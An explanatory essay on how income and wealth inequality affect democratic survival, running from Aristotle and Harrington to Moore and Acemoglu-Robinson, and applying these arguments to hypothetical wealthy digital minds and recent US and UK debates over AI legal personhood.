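# Economic inequality and the survival of democracy, and what the record implies for humans and richer digital minds

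## The question and the measures of inequality and democratic survival

Political scientists and economists have long studied how the distribution of income and wealth affects a country's form of government. An old claim holds that democracy needs a broad middle class, or at least rough equality of conditions, and will not last long in a country split between a few rich people and many poor ones. Inequality could undermine democracy in several ways. The rich may turn against democracy because they fear redistribution, meaning taxes and transfers that move income or wealth from richer to poorer people. Poorer voters may back a leader who promises to break the power of the rich and then takes control of the courts. Elections may also continue while the wealthy get most of what they want from government. A competing view holds that newly rich groups without political power have often founded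 democracies because they wanted protection for what they owned.

The evidence comes from human societies, but the same ideas bear on a more speculative question. Does the human record suggest that a democracy would last if digital minds became members and held most of its resources? A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware, whether an AI system or an emulated human brain (a simulation detailed enough to reproduce a particular person's thinking). A "digital member" is a digital mind that belongs to the political community, with or without a vote.

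Whether democracy survives is a separate and narrower question than whether digital minds should have a vote, and human history offers at least some evidence on it. Theorists of democracy disagree about whether the vote belongs to everyone whom a decision affects or to everyone who must obey it. On either view, one still has to settle which kinds of being have interests that count.

### Why the gap in resources could be large

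The idea that digital minds would be richer than humans is a supposition, but Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, give most of the reasons for taking it seriously. The first is that anyone with spare hardware can copy software exactly, and manufacturers will keep building hardware as long as its output covers the cost. Population growth that would take humans several centuries could then happen in a fraction of one human lifetime, and each new copy would start work with its abilities already developed.

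Digital minds would probably also be cheap to support. Shulman and Bostrom expect the necessary hardware to cost far less than supporting a human brain and body, and they note that virtual goods tend to cost less than the housing and transport that humans need. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, and they think it likely that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than people, given enough hardware. At a thousand times human speed, a year's thinking takes less than nine hours. Since extra speed costs money, a digital mind could also spend its wealth on more subjective time, with nearly proportional returns at low speeds, while few billionaires have as good a use for more money.

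Low living costs lead to high saving. Suppose a human and a digital mind each earn 100 a year. The human spends 80 and saves 20, while the digital mind spends 5 on electricity and hardware and saves 95. If both start with nothing and earn the same return, the digital mind's fortune will always be 4.75 times the human's, which is a modest ratio by the standards of human inequality. A gap of thousands to one would also require higher earnings from speed, a working life without retirement or death, or early ownership of something scarce.

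But Shulman and Bostrom also describe an economy in which producers keep making copies until a copy's wage only just covers its running cost. Wages would then fall towards machine subsistence, a level on which humans might starve. Digital workers would be numerous and poor, and the income would go to the owners of hardware, energy, land and firms. Copying might therefore make digital minds rich collectively but leave most of them with very little each. Whether they grew rich at all would depend on whether the law let them own property.

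### AI systems and the law in 2026

AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) explains that US law does not currently recognise AI systems as legal persons, meaning bearers of rights and duties of their own. Whatever an AI agent earns therefore belongs to a human being or company. The position in Britain is similar. In July 2025 the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, published a discussion paper that traces many legal difficulties to AI systems' lack of legal personality, according to MLex's *UK Law Commission highlights AI's impact on law, potential remedies* (2025). Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises "radical" option of granting AI legal personality* reported that the commission doubted any existing system was advanced enough to warrant that status, but expected lawmakers to consider the option increasingly if the technology moved fast.

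The law can grant property rights without a vote, as it does for corporations, which can own land and sue their debtors. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026), a paper that opposes personhood for AI, distinguishes natural persons, who have inalienable rights, from "juristic" persons such as corporations, which have some of the same rights for practical reasons.

Several American states have passed laws denying legal personhood to AI systems. Under a 2022 rule in the Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), artificial intelligence, along with animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", "shall not be granted personhood", though existing corporations keep theirs. The Utah Legislature (2024) forbade every governmental entity in the state to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, and defined personhood broadly enough to rule out the kind corporations have as well as the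 kind humans have. Tennessee followed this year with Public Chapter 781, under which the word "person" in the state's code does not cover AI, algorithms, software or any machine. FastDemocracy (2025), which has tracked the bill since its introduction, gives 28 April 2026 as the date the companion bill became Public Chapter 781. The sponsors' reasons, listed in Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), included attempts in Wyoming and abroad to run AI systems for public office.

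AI Frontiers counts four states with such bans, the fourth being North Dakota. But according to Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), North Dakota legislators removed the prohibition from the bill before passing it, leaving only a general definition of "person". AI Frontiers counts twelve states that have had such bills since 2022. Oklahoma's House passed its version 94 to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Missouri's Senate passed a bill that would have expressly barred AI from owning property, but a House committee unanimously rejected it, according to Wired (2026). Its sponsor is working on a new draft.

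These laws change little for now, since they withhold rights that AI systems do not have. According to AI Frontiers, their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood on their own initiative. Utah's law may not survive even to do that, because the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, has challenged it in court. The Regulatory Review listed the case as pending in June 2026.

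Delaware, the legal home of more than two million companies, may go the other way. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes an "artificial intelligence company" managed day to day by an AI agent. At the agent's direction, the company could hold and sell property, take on obligations and go to court. Its single member, a person or another entity, would have to keep it adequately funded but would mostly escape liability for its debts. The scheme would run as a supervised trial, exclude banking and expire after 30 months. Both writers have a stake in it, since Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State and Nay heads the firm that leads the project. The proposal is still a draft, and the legislature will not take it up before 2027, according to Spotlight Delaware (2026). Hoel and Aguirre think it would give the agent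 corporate rights in practice. The agent would legally own nothing, but it would control the company's property, and control of a fortune may matter as much politically as ownership.

### Three arrangements

"Rich digital members" could describe very different communities, and the human record may bear on each of them differently.

Suppose first that a few rich digital minds can vote. Humans are still nearly all of the electorate, and any extra power the digital minds have comes from their money. The nearest human parallel is a democracy with a few extremely rich citizens.

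If many rich digital members have votes, they could outvote the humans as well as outspend them. Copying makes this situation easy to create, by accident or design. AI Frontiers points out that if each copy of an AI system could vote, one firm might gain political power by creating its own voters.

Digital minds may also be rich but have no votes, owning property and making contracts as corporations do now. The human counterpart is a group that has grown rich but has no share in political power. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, an essay on one of the exclusion bills, raises the worry that even this limited legal personhood would let AI systems accumulate resources and concentrate power. AI Frontiers raises the same concern but adds that a sufficiently powerful AI might do so without any legal status.

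The number of digital members and their wealth per head need to be considered separately. If 1,000 humans share a tenth of a community's wealth and ten digital members share the rest, each digital member has 900 times as much as the average human. If 9,000 digital members share the same nine tenths, they are no richer per head than the humans. The more digital members there are, the larger the share of wealth they must hold together for each to be much richer than the average human.

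The pace of change could matter too. *Moral Status and Political Membership*, a chapter in *Political Theory of the Digital Age* (2023), distinguishes a "slow and relatively harmonious" integration of AI into human life from a "fast and radical" one. Merchants and manufacturers who grew rich without political power usually did so over generations, so comparisons with them fit the slow case better.

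### Measures of inequality

The most common measure is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. (Some sources multiply it by 100.) For a small group, it equals the sum of the income differences between every pair of people, divided by the mean income times the square of the number of people. If five people earn 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100, the differences between the ten pairs add up to 400. The mean is 40, and 40 times 25 is 1,000, so the Gini is 0.40. The coefficient cannot reach 1 in a group of five. If one person earned everything, it would be 0.80, and this maximum approaches 1 as the population grows.

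A single number has to leave something out, and quite different societies can share a Gini:

| Incomes of the five | Gini | Share of the richest person | Income of the poorest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 30, 70, 80 | 0.40 | 40% | 10 |
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 100 | 0.40 | 50% | 10 |
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 120 | 0.40 | 60% | 20 |

In the last row, one person is very rich and the other four are equal to each other, with nobody in between. In the top row, two people are well off and might restrain each other. This difference matters if a middle class or a lone oligarch decides whether democracy survives, but the Gini does not capture it.

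Top shares partly fill this gap. A top income share is the fraction of all income that goes to the richest 1% or 10%. Researchers often calculate it from tax records, because household surveys tend to miss the very rich. A top wealth share is the equivalent fraction for wealth, which is what people own minus their debts. Wealth is nearly always more unequal than income, sometimes by a wide margin. Sweden, for example, has long combined fairly equal incomes with very unequal private wealth.

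Reliable income figures are often missing for earlier periods and poorer countries, so scholars measure inequality in land instead. They usually calculate a Gini coefficient for farm sizes from an agricultural census. Because the census covers farms, this measure leaves out landless labourers unless scholars add them. A district with a few estates of equal size and thousands of landless workers could therefore be recorded as perfectly equal.

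Between-group inequality measures how much average income differs between ethnic, religious or other identity groups. It can change even if every individual's income stays the same. In the earlier example, five people earn 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100. If the two richest belong to one group and the other three to another, the group averages are 70 and 20. If the person who earns 40 forms one group and the other four form the second, both averages are 40 and there is no gap.

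The measures diverge because they respond to different events. A stock-market boom raises the top wealth share but may barely change wages. Land reform can break up estates while incomes in the cities stay just as unequal. An oil discovery in one region may enrich one ethnic group without much effect on the national Gini. A finding that "inequality" harms democracy therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind of inequality the researchers measured.

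### Measures of democracy and its survival

Democracy raises a similar problem. Some scholars classify each country as democratic or not in each year. Under one widely used rule, developed by Adam Przeworski and his collaborators, a country is democratic if voters choose the legislature and (directly or through it) the chief executive, if several parties compete, and if power has changed hands under the same electoral rules. The last condition produces some awkward cases. Botswana held regular multiparty elections after independence in 1966, but the rule classified it as a dictatorship for decades because the same party won every election until 2024. Other yes-or-no measures replace that condition with requirements that elections be free and that enough adults can vote.

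The main alternative is to have experts score countries by degree. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) asks several specialists on each country about topics such as the fairness of elections, press freedom and the independence of judges. A statistical model then adjusts for some raters being stricter than others and combines the answers into indices from 0 to 1. These scores pick up gradual change, which a yes-or-no coding misses until a country crosses the threshold. But they also rest on judgement, so a general shift of mood among experts could move them even when little had changed in the countries themselves.

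Researchers can use either kind of measure to study three outcomes. Democratization is a change from authoritarian to democratic rule. Democratic breakdown is the end of a democracy, by coup or otherwise. Democratic erosion is the gradual weakening of courts, legislatures, media and elections by an elected government. If the threshold for democracy is 0.5, a country whose score falls from 0.85 to 0.60 has suffered serious erosion but no breakdown. A fall from 0.52 to 0.48 counts as a breakdown, though citizens may have noticed little change.

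The outcomes also concern different sets of countries, since only authoritarian countries can democratize and only democracies can break down or erode. Inequality might keep dictatorships from democratizing without endangering existing democracies, or the reverse. Comparing today's democracies with today's dictatorships cannot separate these possibilities. If the democracies are more equal, that may be because equal countries democratize more often, because equal democracies last longer, or because democratic governments reduce inequality.

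If digital members have votes, the relevant outcomes are breakdown and erosion, since the community starts out as a democracy. Democratization also matters when rich digital minds lack votes, because they might press for admission as excluded human groups did. Their presence would also complicate how countries are coded. Under a rule that requires most adults to have the vote, a country where voteless digital adults outnumbered human adults would no longer count as a democracy, even if its human citizens voted as before.

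## The middle-class argument from Aristotle to Barrington Moore

The claim that stable government needs a strong middle class goes back at least to the fourth century BC. In *Politics*, Aristotle asked which constitution would suit most cities, given citizens of ordinary virtue and education. He recommended one in which the middle class is stronger than the rich and the poor together, or at least than either alone.

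Later writers kept much of this conclusion but gave different reasons for it. Four claims run through the tradition, and a society can meet the conditions for one while failing another:

- **Moderation:** a large middle class prevents the rich and the poor from pushing their conflict to extremes.
- **The habit of ruling and being ruled:** people of similar means can take turns at commanding and obeying.
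- **Independence from private domination:** citizens who can support themselves do not have to vote as an employer or landlord wishes.
- **Balance of power:** nobody can take over the state if nobody owns most of what the state depends on.

Aristotle used the word "democracy" for rule by the poor in their own interest, which he considered a defective form of government, like oligarchy. But he thought democracies were safer and lasted longer than oligarchies because their middle class was larger and had a greater share in government. Modern scholars took up this claim about survival.

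### Moderation

In Aristotle's account, the poor covet the property of the rich, while people in the middle neither covet their neighbours' goods nor own enough for others to plot against them. Without a middle class, whichever side wins a conflict between rich and poor treats political supremacy as its prize. The rich set up an oligarchy or the poor set up a democracy, and either may turn into a tyranny. A strong middle class "turns the scale" and prevents either side from dominating.

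A count of votes shows how this could work. Suppose an assembly has 15 rich citizens, 45 poor ones and 40 in the middle. The poor cannot confiscate the estates of the rich without middle-class support, and the rich need the same support to take the vote away from the poor. The middle citizens need no special virtue to block both moves, as long as they dislike both confiscation and oligarchy. If there are instead 10 rich citizens, 70 poor ones and 20 in the middle, the poor can win alone, and the rich have a motive to abolish the assembly. Economists later built formal models of class conflict on similar reasoning.

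Aristotle had little evidence for his argument. He claimed that large cities suffered less from faction because they had more middle-class citizens, and that the best lawgivers, such as Solon of Athens, came from the middle class. But he conceded that the middle form of government had "rarely, if ever, existed", so he mostly inferred its merits from the failures of other cities.

The American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset gave the moderation claim its best-known modern form. Democratic Erosion (2020), a website on threats to democracy, quotes his claim that a large middle class can reward moderate parties and penalise extremist ones. He thought a diamond-shaped class structure, with most people near the middle, was more stable than a pyramid with a mass of poor workers at the bottom. In his view, uneducated poor people were easily drawn to extremes.

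Lipset's *Some Social Requisites of Democracy* (1959) compared countries by average wealth, industrialisation, urbanisation and education, so it did not test this mechanism directly. Income per head averaged $695 in the stable democracies of Europe and the English-speaking world, against $308 in Europe's dictatorships and unstable democracies, but a country can have a high average income and a small middle class. Lipset also thought that extremism came more from the upheaval of rapid development than from poverty itself. In *The Social Requisites of Democracy Revisited* (1994), he gave culture and legitimacy a large place beside economics.

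Scholars still disagree about the wider question of whether and how income affects democracy. *Income and the eventual rise of democracy* (Debowicz, 2025) describes three camps. The first holds that development brings more liberal rights, the second holds that falls in income lead to democratization, and the third stresses institutions or culture and doubts that income matters.

Interwar Germany is an awkward case for the claim that the middle class moderates politics, as Lipset recognised. In his 1960 book *Political Man*, he described Nazism as an extremism of the centre, with much of its support among shopkeepers, artisans and small farmers. Later studies found Nazi voters in every class, though many were still middle class. Aristotle had described middling citizens as the most secure people in the city, but those who fear losing their savings or status may behave quite differently. A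 count of middle incomes would not show whether people had this fear.

### The habit of ruling and being ruled

Aristotle also thought that extreme wealth and extreme poverty made people unfit to be citizens, whom he defined as those who share in both governing and being governed. Boys raised in luxury, he argued, don't learn to obey even at school, and they grow up unwilling and unable to accept authority. The very poor learn only to submit and don't know how to command. A city made up of these two groups is a city of masters and slaves, in which the rich feel contempt and the poor feel envy.

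Under the moderation claim, the vote count above could restrain citizens who despised each other and never met. This claim depends instead on a habit, which citizens have to practice. If Aristotle is right about upbringing, a democracy might protect itself by mixing the classes in schools, juries, armies and public offices, even if it did not redistribute wealth.

Alexis de Tocqueville, a French aristocrat who toured the United States in 1831 and 1832, put habits at the centre of his account. He used "equality of conditions" to mean a society without hereditary ranks, in which people expected to rise or fall and no family had a permanent right to deference. Incomes could still be unequal. *Democracy in America* distinguishes this democratic "state of society" from democratic institutions. Tocqueville thought this state of society made people want to judge everything for themselves and gave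 them a contempt for tradition and forms. He also thought it turned them towards commerce, because someone too poor to live without working but rich enough not to fear want would look for ways to do better.

Such habits do not guarantee free government. Tocqueville worried that equals absorbed in private business might leave everything to a protective central state. He thought social equality made an aristocracy hard to restore, but that a people of equals could still end up under a despot.

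Tocqueville thought industry might also undo equality of conditions from within. Factory owners divide the work because a man who performs the same small task every day works faster and more cheaply. They build larger factories because these also lower costs, and large factories attract rich and capable men. The worker who spends years making the heads of pins becomes good at little else, while his employer learns to survey the whole business. One man therefore gets used to obeying and the other to commanding, habits that Aristotle feared people would learn from their upbringing and that they now learn at work. Tocqueville considered this new aristocracy harsh but, so far, confined and not very dangerous, because manufacturers had no common spirit and owed their workers nothing beyond wages. He still told the friends of democracy to watch it anxiously.

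### Independence from private domination

Rousseau (1762), in *The Social Contract*, asked for a more limited equality. Wealth could differ, but no citizen should be rich enough to buy another or so poor that he had to sell himself. He reasoned that whenever one person depends on another, the state loses some of its strength. The law is supposed to express what citizens want for the whole community, but a man who fears losing his livelihood will support what his patron wants, so the patron in effect has several votes.

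In a note, Rousseau added that a state which wants to be stable should tolerate neither rich men nor beggars. Public liberty is always traded between them, he wrote, because "the one buys, and the other sells". Since a sale needs both a buyer and a seller, the state could prevent it either by limiting large fortunes or by making sure that even its poorest citizens have enough to refuse an offer. Rousseau wanted to bring the extremes closer together, and he expected this to require constant legislation because the force of circumstances always tends to destroy equality.

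The English political writer James Harrington had made a similar point about food a century earlier, in *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656). He argued that men depend on riches "of necessity and by the teeth", since whoever lacks bread becomes the servant of the man who will feed him, and a man who feeds a whole people rules them.

Dependence also varies with the rules for voting. In elections to the Prussian state parliament, voters declared their choice aloud until 1918, so a landlord's agent could hear how farm workers voted. A secret ballot gives such workers some independence without raising their wages, but it cannot protect them if they strike or speak at a meeting.

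### Balance of power

Harrington's main argument was that the form of government depends on who can pay for an army. Thomas Hobbes had rested government on the "public sword". Harrington replied that an army must hold that sword, and that an army is "a beast that has a great belly, and must be fed". In a farming country, the owners of the land feed the army. If one man owns about three quarters of the land, the result is absolute monarchy. If nobles own that share, they and the king govern together in a mixed monarchy. If the people own enough land that no small group outweighs them, the natural government is a commonwealth, or republic.

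Harrington argued that a government that does not match the ownership of land will not last, because either the rulers will change who owns the land or the owners will change the government. He thought this had happened in England, which he called Oceana, after a statute allowed nobles to sell their estates and weakened the landed support of the throne. He thought a roughly even split of land between nobles and people was especially dangerous, because each side is strong enough to fight but neither is strong enough to win. He wrote that the people consumed the nobility in Athens and the nobility consumed the people in Rome.

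To keep the balance in place, Harrington proposed an "agrarian", a permanent law limiting how much land one person could hold. Pepys Diary, a website that annotates Samuel Pepys's journal, gives the limit as land yielding £2,000 a year. This was generous, since if all the land in the country yielded £10 million a year, 5,000 people could own all of it. The site adds that a third of the senate would leave office each year and stay out for three years. Harrington did not want to abolish the gentry, and he criticised Niccolò Machiavelli for suggesting that a republic must destroy them. He thought the gentry would ruin a popular government if they outweighed the people, but were otherwise its "life and soul".

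Harrington worried less about money than about land. A rich man in Rome might buy a following, but such attempts had seldom or never succeeded, because wealth without land had no "root or foothold". He made an exception for places that lived by trade, such as Holland and Genoa, where money could bring as much power as land, and most rich countries now resemble those places.

Aristotle had considered what a city should do about one person who upsets the balance. He supposed that some people might have so much more virtue and political ability than everyone else that laws made for equals would not fit them. Such a man would be like "a God among men", and anyone who tried to legislate for him would get the answer that the lions in a fable gave the hares who demanded equality. (In the usual version, the lions ask where the hares' claws and teeth are.) Aristotle thought that other citizens should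 gladly obey such a man as king. But he confined this conclusion to people of superior virtue, so it does not apply to people who are merely rich.

Greek democracies used ostracism against people whose wealth or number of friends made them too powerful. Athenians could vote once a year to hold an ostracism. If at least 6,000 citizens then cast votes by scratching names on pieces of pottery, the man with the most votes had to leave for ten years, though he kept his property and citizenship. Aristotle found "a kind of political justice" in this, but he complained that cities had used it for factional ends and thought it better to design the state so that nobody grew too powerful. Because each ostracism removed only one man, a city could hardly use it to exile its whole propertied class.

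Aristotle said that when rich men claimed a right to rule, the many could reply that together they were richer than the few. This argument also depends on how wealth is distributed, because it fails once a small group owns more than everyone else combined.

These arguments lead to different judgments of the three five-person societies discussed earlier, although each has a Gini of 0.40. Suppose the incomes are rents from land and a person needs 15 to live. With incomes of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100, three people fall between the extremes, so Aristotle might prefer this society, though one of the five cannot live without help. With incomes of 20, 20, 20, 20 and 120, nobody has to sell himself, which meets half of Rousseau's condition, but one man holds 60% of the land and Harrington would expect a struggle. With incomes of 10, 10, 30, 70 and 80, the two largest owners hold three quarters of the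 land, which is Harrington's threshold for rule by the few.

### Landlords, bourgeoisie and workers

In *Social Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (1966), the American sociologist Barrington Moore focused on the middle class's relations with landlords rather than its size. He summed up part of his argument as "No bourgeois, no democracy", using "bourgeois" for the urban class of merchants, manufacturers and professionals. But he thought democracy also depended on how landlords made their money and whether the bourgeoisie allied with them against peasants and workers.

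Many English landlords had turned to producing wool and grain for the market. They enclosed common land and pushed peasants off it, and their profits came to depend more on trade than on the king's power to force people to work. They came to share interests with merchants, and many from both groups opposed the crown in the civil war of the 1640s. By the nineteenth century England had no large peasantry for a reactionary movement to recruit, and the landed class gave up power gradually.

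In eastern Germany the great landowners, the Junkers, also sold grain, but they grew it with workers whom law and custom tied to the estates. They needed a strong state to control these workers, and they supplied many of its officers and officials. German industrialists, who feared socialism, joined the landowners as junior partners, and the two groups sealed their alliance in 1879 with tariffs on iron and rye. Moore thought this coalition blocked parliamentary government and prepared the way for fascism.

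China shows that removing the landlords is not enough to produce democracy. Under the empire, the landed upper class lived on rents and government posts, merchants never became an independent political force, and a large peasantry remained on the land. After the empire fell, peasant revolution helped bring the Communists to power in 1949. They broke up the estates and distributed the land to peasants. For a few years this came close to meeting Harrington's condition for a commonwealth, but democracy did not follow.

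England is just as hard to reconcile with a simple claim about equality, because enclosure made landholding more unequal. The historian David Cannadine reports that around 1880 fewer than 5,000 people owned nearly three quarters of the British Isles. By Harrington's rule they should have governed, and to a considerable extent they still did. Yet in 1884 Parliament extended the vote to a majority of adult men. Much of the country's wealth by then came from industry and trade, so the distribution of land no longer matched the balance of power.

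Moore's account of Germany has also attracted criticism. From 1871, the German Empire let nearly all men over 25 vote for its national parliament, at a time when Britain still excluded many workers. However, the German parliament could not dismiss the government. David Blackbourn and Geoff Eley argued in the 1980s that German businessmen were not as weak as Moore supposed. They had obtained the markets, courts and commercial law they wanted without parliamentary rule, and may not have needed it.

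In *Capitalist Development and Democracy* (1992), Dietrich Rueschemeyer, Evelyne Huber Stephens and John Stephens objected more broadly. They compared Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean and concluded that the organised working class had been a more consistent democratic force than the middle class. As Leventoglu (2014) explains, they accepted that middle classes played a part in transitions but found them often ambivalent about democracy for the classes below them. Middle-class people wanted to be included themselves, but they supported votes for workers mainly when they needed workers as allies, and sometimes backed authoritarian rule once they felt threatened from below.

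Rueschemeyer and his co-authors argued that capitalist development helps democracy because it weakens large landowners and brings workers together in factories and cities, where they can organise unions and parties. This is a version of the balance-of-power claim in which moderation plays little part. It also contradicts Lipset's view that the lower classes are naturally drawn to extremists. They allowed for exceptions, chiefly where a charismatic leader or a party tied to the state had mobilised the workers, as Juan Perón did in Argentina.

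Statistical studies have not identified a single group as the driver of democratization. Kurzman and Leahey (2011), in *Intellectuals and Democratization*, studied changes in democracy scores between 1989 and 1996 and found larger gains where more adults had higher education, their proxy for intellectuals. They had also found that intellectuals were important in the democratic revolutions of the decade before the First World War. But their proxies for the middle class and the working class had significant effects too, which fits the idea that democratic movements need a coalition. Because the data describe whole countries, they cannot show who joined these movements or what they wanted.

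### Classical Athens as a test

Athens, which Aristotle knew at first hand, was a democracy from about 508 to 322 BC, with two short interruptions. In *The Rise and Fall of Classical Greece* (2015), the historian Josiah Ober drew on work by Geoffrey Kron and others to estimate how unequal it was in the fourth century. The Gini for wealth among citizens was probably about 0.7, which would not be unusual in a rich democracy today. Income was more equal, with a Gini of around 0.4 for the whole population, including slaves. Historians estimate that rather less than a tenth of citizens owned about a third of the land. These figures are rough because they come from scattered evidence about wages, estates and the number of men liable for special taxes.

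The Athenian figures count against any claim that democracy needs equal fortunes. They fit Harrington's argument better, because a third of the land is far below his threshold of three quarters, and most citizens who owned land worked modest plots. Athens also met Rousseau's condition in one important respect. In the early sixth century BC, Solon had banned loans secured on the borrower's body, so a citizen could no longer fall into slavery for debt.

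Athens had unusually strong institutions to support the habit of ruling and being ruled in turn. It chose the members of the Council of 500 and the large juries by lot, and no citizen could serve on the council more than twice in his life. By the fourth century the city also paid citizens to attend the assembly, so poor men could afford to take part. Aristotle distrusted democracies that paid the poor to govern, but the Athenian one proved durable.

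Athens also shows why it is hard to tell what caused what. The rich had to pay for warships and festivals, and an ambitious man who tried to avoid the expense could expect a hostile jury. In an earlier book, *Mass and Elite in Democratic Athens* (1989), Ober argued that poor citizens used their political power and control of the courts to keep the wealthy in check. If so, limited inequality in Athens may have been a result of democracy at least as much as a reason it survived.

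Oligarchies interrupted Athenian democracy in 411 and 404 BC. Wealthy Athenians helped set them up amid military disaster, the second time with Spartan backing, and both fell within about a year. Democracy ended in 322, after Macedon defeated Athens and imposed a property qualification for citizenship, so conflict between Athenian classes was not the main cause.

### The people outside the balance

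These figures concern a privileged part of the population. By common estimates, Athens in the fourth century had about 30,000 adult male citizens in a population of perhaps 250,000, or roughly one resident in eight. Tens of thousands of residents were slaves. Resident foreigners, called metics, paid taxes and served in the army but could not vote or normally own land, though some were rich. Citizen women could not vote either, and by law a woman could not make a contract on her own worth more than a measure of barley.

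Aristotle defended these exclusions, arguing in the first book of *Politics* that some people are slaves by nature and that husbands should rule their wives. His warning against a city of masters and slaves applied only to relations among citizens. Tocqueville opposed slavery and wrote at length about it, but he still described Americans as living in equality of conditions when about two million people in the country were slaves.

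Slavery complicates the classical claims. The historian Moses Finley argued that Greek freedom and Greek slavery advanced together. Once rich Athenians could no longer make poorer citizens their dependants, they bought foreigners as slaves, so the independence that Rousseau later prized rested partly on slavery. Owning slaves may also have given rich and middling citizens a common interest, which would have eased conflict between them for reasons that had little to do with their incomes.

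Aristotle's argument about upbringing has a different problem, which is that many Athenians spent their days giving orders to slaves and women, yet took turns governing with other male citizens for nearly two centuries. Dominating others at home evidently did not make them unfit to treat someone as an equal in public, as long as they recognised that person as a fellow citizen.

Modern scholars have drawn similar boundaries, sometimes without noticing. Lipset's 1959 list of stable democracies included Switzerland, even though women could not vote in national elections there until 1971.

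## How fear of redistribution could turn the rich against democracy

Aristotle's fear that the poor would covet the property of the rich has a modern counterpart in economics. If most voters earn less than the average, they can vote to tax the rich and share out the proceeds. The rich can foresee this and may prefer to do without elections. Greater inequality increases both what these voters could gain and what the rich could lose. Economists have built this idea into models that predict when dictatorships and democracies end, but the predictions hold only if the poor behave in particular ways.

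### What the median voter wants

Meltzer and Richard (1981), in *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government*, tried to explain why elected governments had come to tax and spend so much. In their model, the government taxes all earnings at one rate and divides the revenue equally among everyone. A few very high incomes pull the mean up, so the median voter (the voter with the middle income) usually earns less than the mean and gains from some taxation.

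In the earlier example, five people earn 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100. The mean is 40 and the median voter earns 30. A 10% tax raises 20 and gives each person 4, so the median voter pays 3 and gains 1 overall, while the richest person pays 10 and loses 6 overall. If taxation wasted nothing, the median voter would want a rate of 100%, which would leave everyone with 40.

Meltzer and Richard credited Tocqueville with the idea that the size of government depends on who can vote and how property is distributed. But they thought his version gave no reason why a majority would stop short of complete equality. They argued that people work less as taxes rise, and some stop working and live on the transfer. Voters foresee this and stop raising the tax once a further increase would cost them more than it brought them. Even a voter who does not work wants a rate below 100%, because beyond some point a higher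 rate would shrink the transfer.

The outcome also depends on who can vote. Under a property qualification, the median voter may earn more than the national average and want no redistribution. Each extension of the vote to poorer people moves the median voter down the income scale and raises the tax. An elite therefore keeps its own taxes lower by restricting the vote to people like itself.

Meltzer and Richard left savings and capital out of the model, so the rich people in it are highly productive workers. They also took the voting rule as given. Later writers asked why the rich would accept a voting rule that cost them so much.

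### What the rich lose

The best-known answer comes from *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), by the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson. Their model starts with a society of two groups, the rich and the poor. The rich make up a share *d* of the population and receive a share *s* of all income, where *s* is larger than *d*. The poor are the remaining majority. If mean income is 1, each rich person earns *s*/*d* and each poor person earns (1 − *s*)/(1 − *d*). Everyone pays tax at the same rate, *t*, and receives the same transfer.

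Taxation wastes some income, and the waste grows faster and faster as the rate rises. Acemoglu and Robinson do not commit themselves to an exact formula, but a convenient choice is that a tax at rate *t* wastes *t*²/2 of mean income. Each person then receives a transfer of *t* − *t*²/2. A small increase in the tax costs a poor person (1 − *s*)/(1 − *d*) for each unit of increase and brings in 1 − *t*. The poor want to raise the tax until these are equal, which happens when

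*t* = (*s* − *d*)/(1 − *d*).

A rich person pays *t* times *s*/*d* and gets back *t* − *t*²/2. The difference, divided by the rich person's original income, is the fraction of income that the rich lose:

[*t*(*s* − *d*) + *d* *t*²/2]/*s*.

The figures below come from applying these two formulas to a society in which the rich are a tenth of the population (*d* = 0.1). They are not Acemoglu and Robinson's own.

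| Share of income going to the rich tenth | Tax the poor choose | Fraction of income the rich lose | Rise in a poor person's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 6% | 1% |
| 30% | 22% | 16% | 3% |
| 45% | 39% | 32% | 12% |
| 60% | 56% | 49% | 35% |

With two groups like these, the Gini coefficient is *s* − *d*, so it ranges from 0.10 in the top row to 0.50 in the bottom row. If mean income is 100, a rich person in the bottom row earns 600, pays 333 in tax and gets 40 back. A poor person earns 44, pays 25 and also gets 40 back.

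The loss grows for two reasons. As Acemoglu and Robinson point out, greater inequality increases the burden on the rich even at an unchanged tax rate, because more of the revenue comes from them. But most of the increase in the table comes from voters raising the tax rate. If they had kept it at 22% when the rich tenth's share doubled from 30% to 60%, the rich would have lost 19% of their income instead of 49%.

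Under the same assumption about waste, the median voter's preferred tax in a society with more than two levels of income is 1 minus the ratio of the median income to the mean. That tax is 25% when incomes are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100, but 50% when they are 20, 20, 20, 20 and 120, although both societies have the same Gini coefficient.

These results also depend on everyone receiving the same transfer. If the government could pay only the poor, the poor would choose a tax rate equal to *s*, and the rich would lose 30% of their income in the second row of the table and 60% in the last. A dictatorship of the rich could also tax everyone and pay only the rich. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that targeted transfers give both sides more to fight over.

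The rich would lose less if they kept some influence in a democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson allow for this by supposing that policy gives some weight to the interests of both groups. In the country where the rich tenth gets 60% of income, suppose a gain to a rich person counts a third as much as the same gain to a poor person. The tax falls from 56% to 36%, and the loss to the rich falls from 49% to 31%. If gains to rich and poor counted equally, the tax would be zero, because redistribution in this model reduces total income. (It ignores the possibility that an extra 10 matters more to someone who has 44 than to someone who has 600.)

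### Why a promise of transfers is not enough

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the rich grant the vote, despite losing so much by it, to avoid something worse. They distinguish *de jure* power, which comes from institutions such as elections and constitutions, from *de facto* power, which comes from what a group can do by force or disruption. In a dictatorship the elite has all the *de jure* power. But a lost war, a bad harvest or a depression may give citizens *de facto* power for a while, because crowds fill the streets and the army may be unwilling or unable to clear them.

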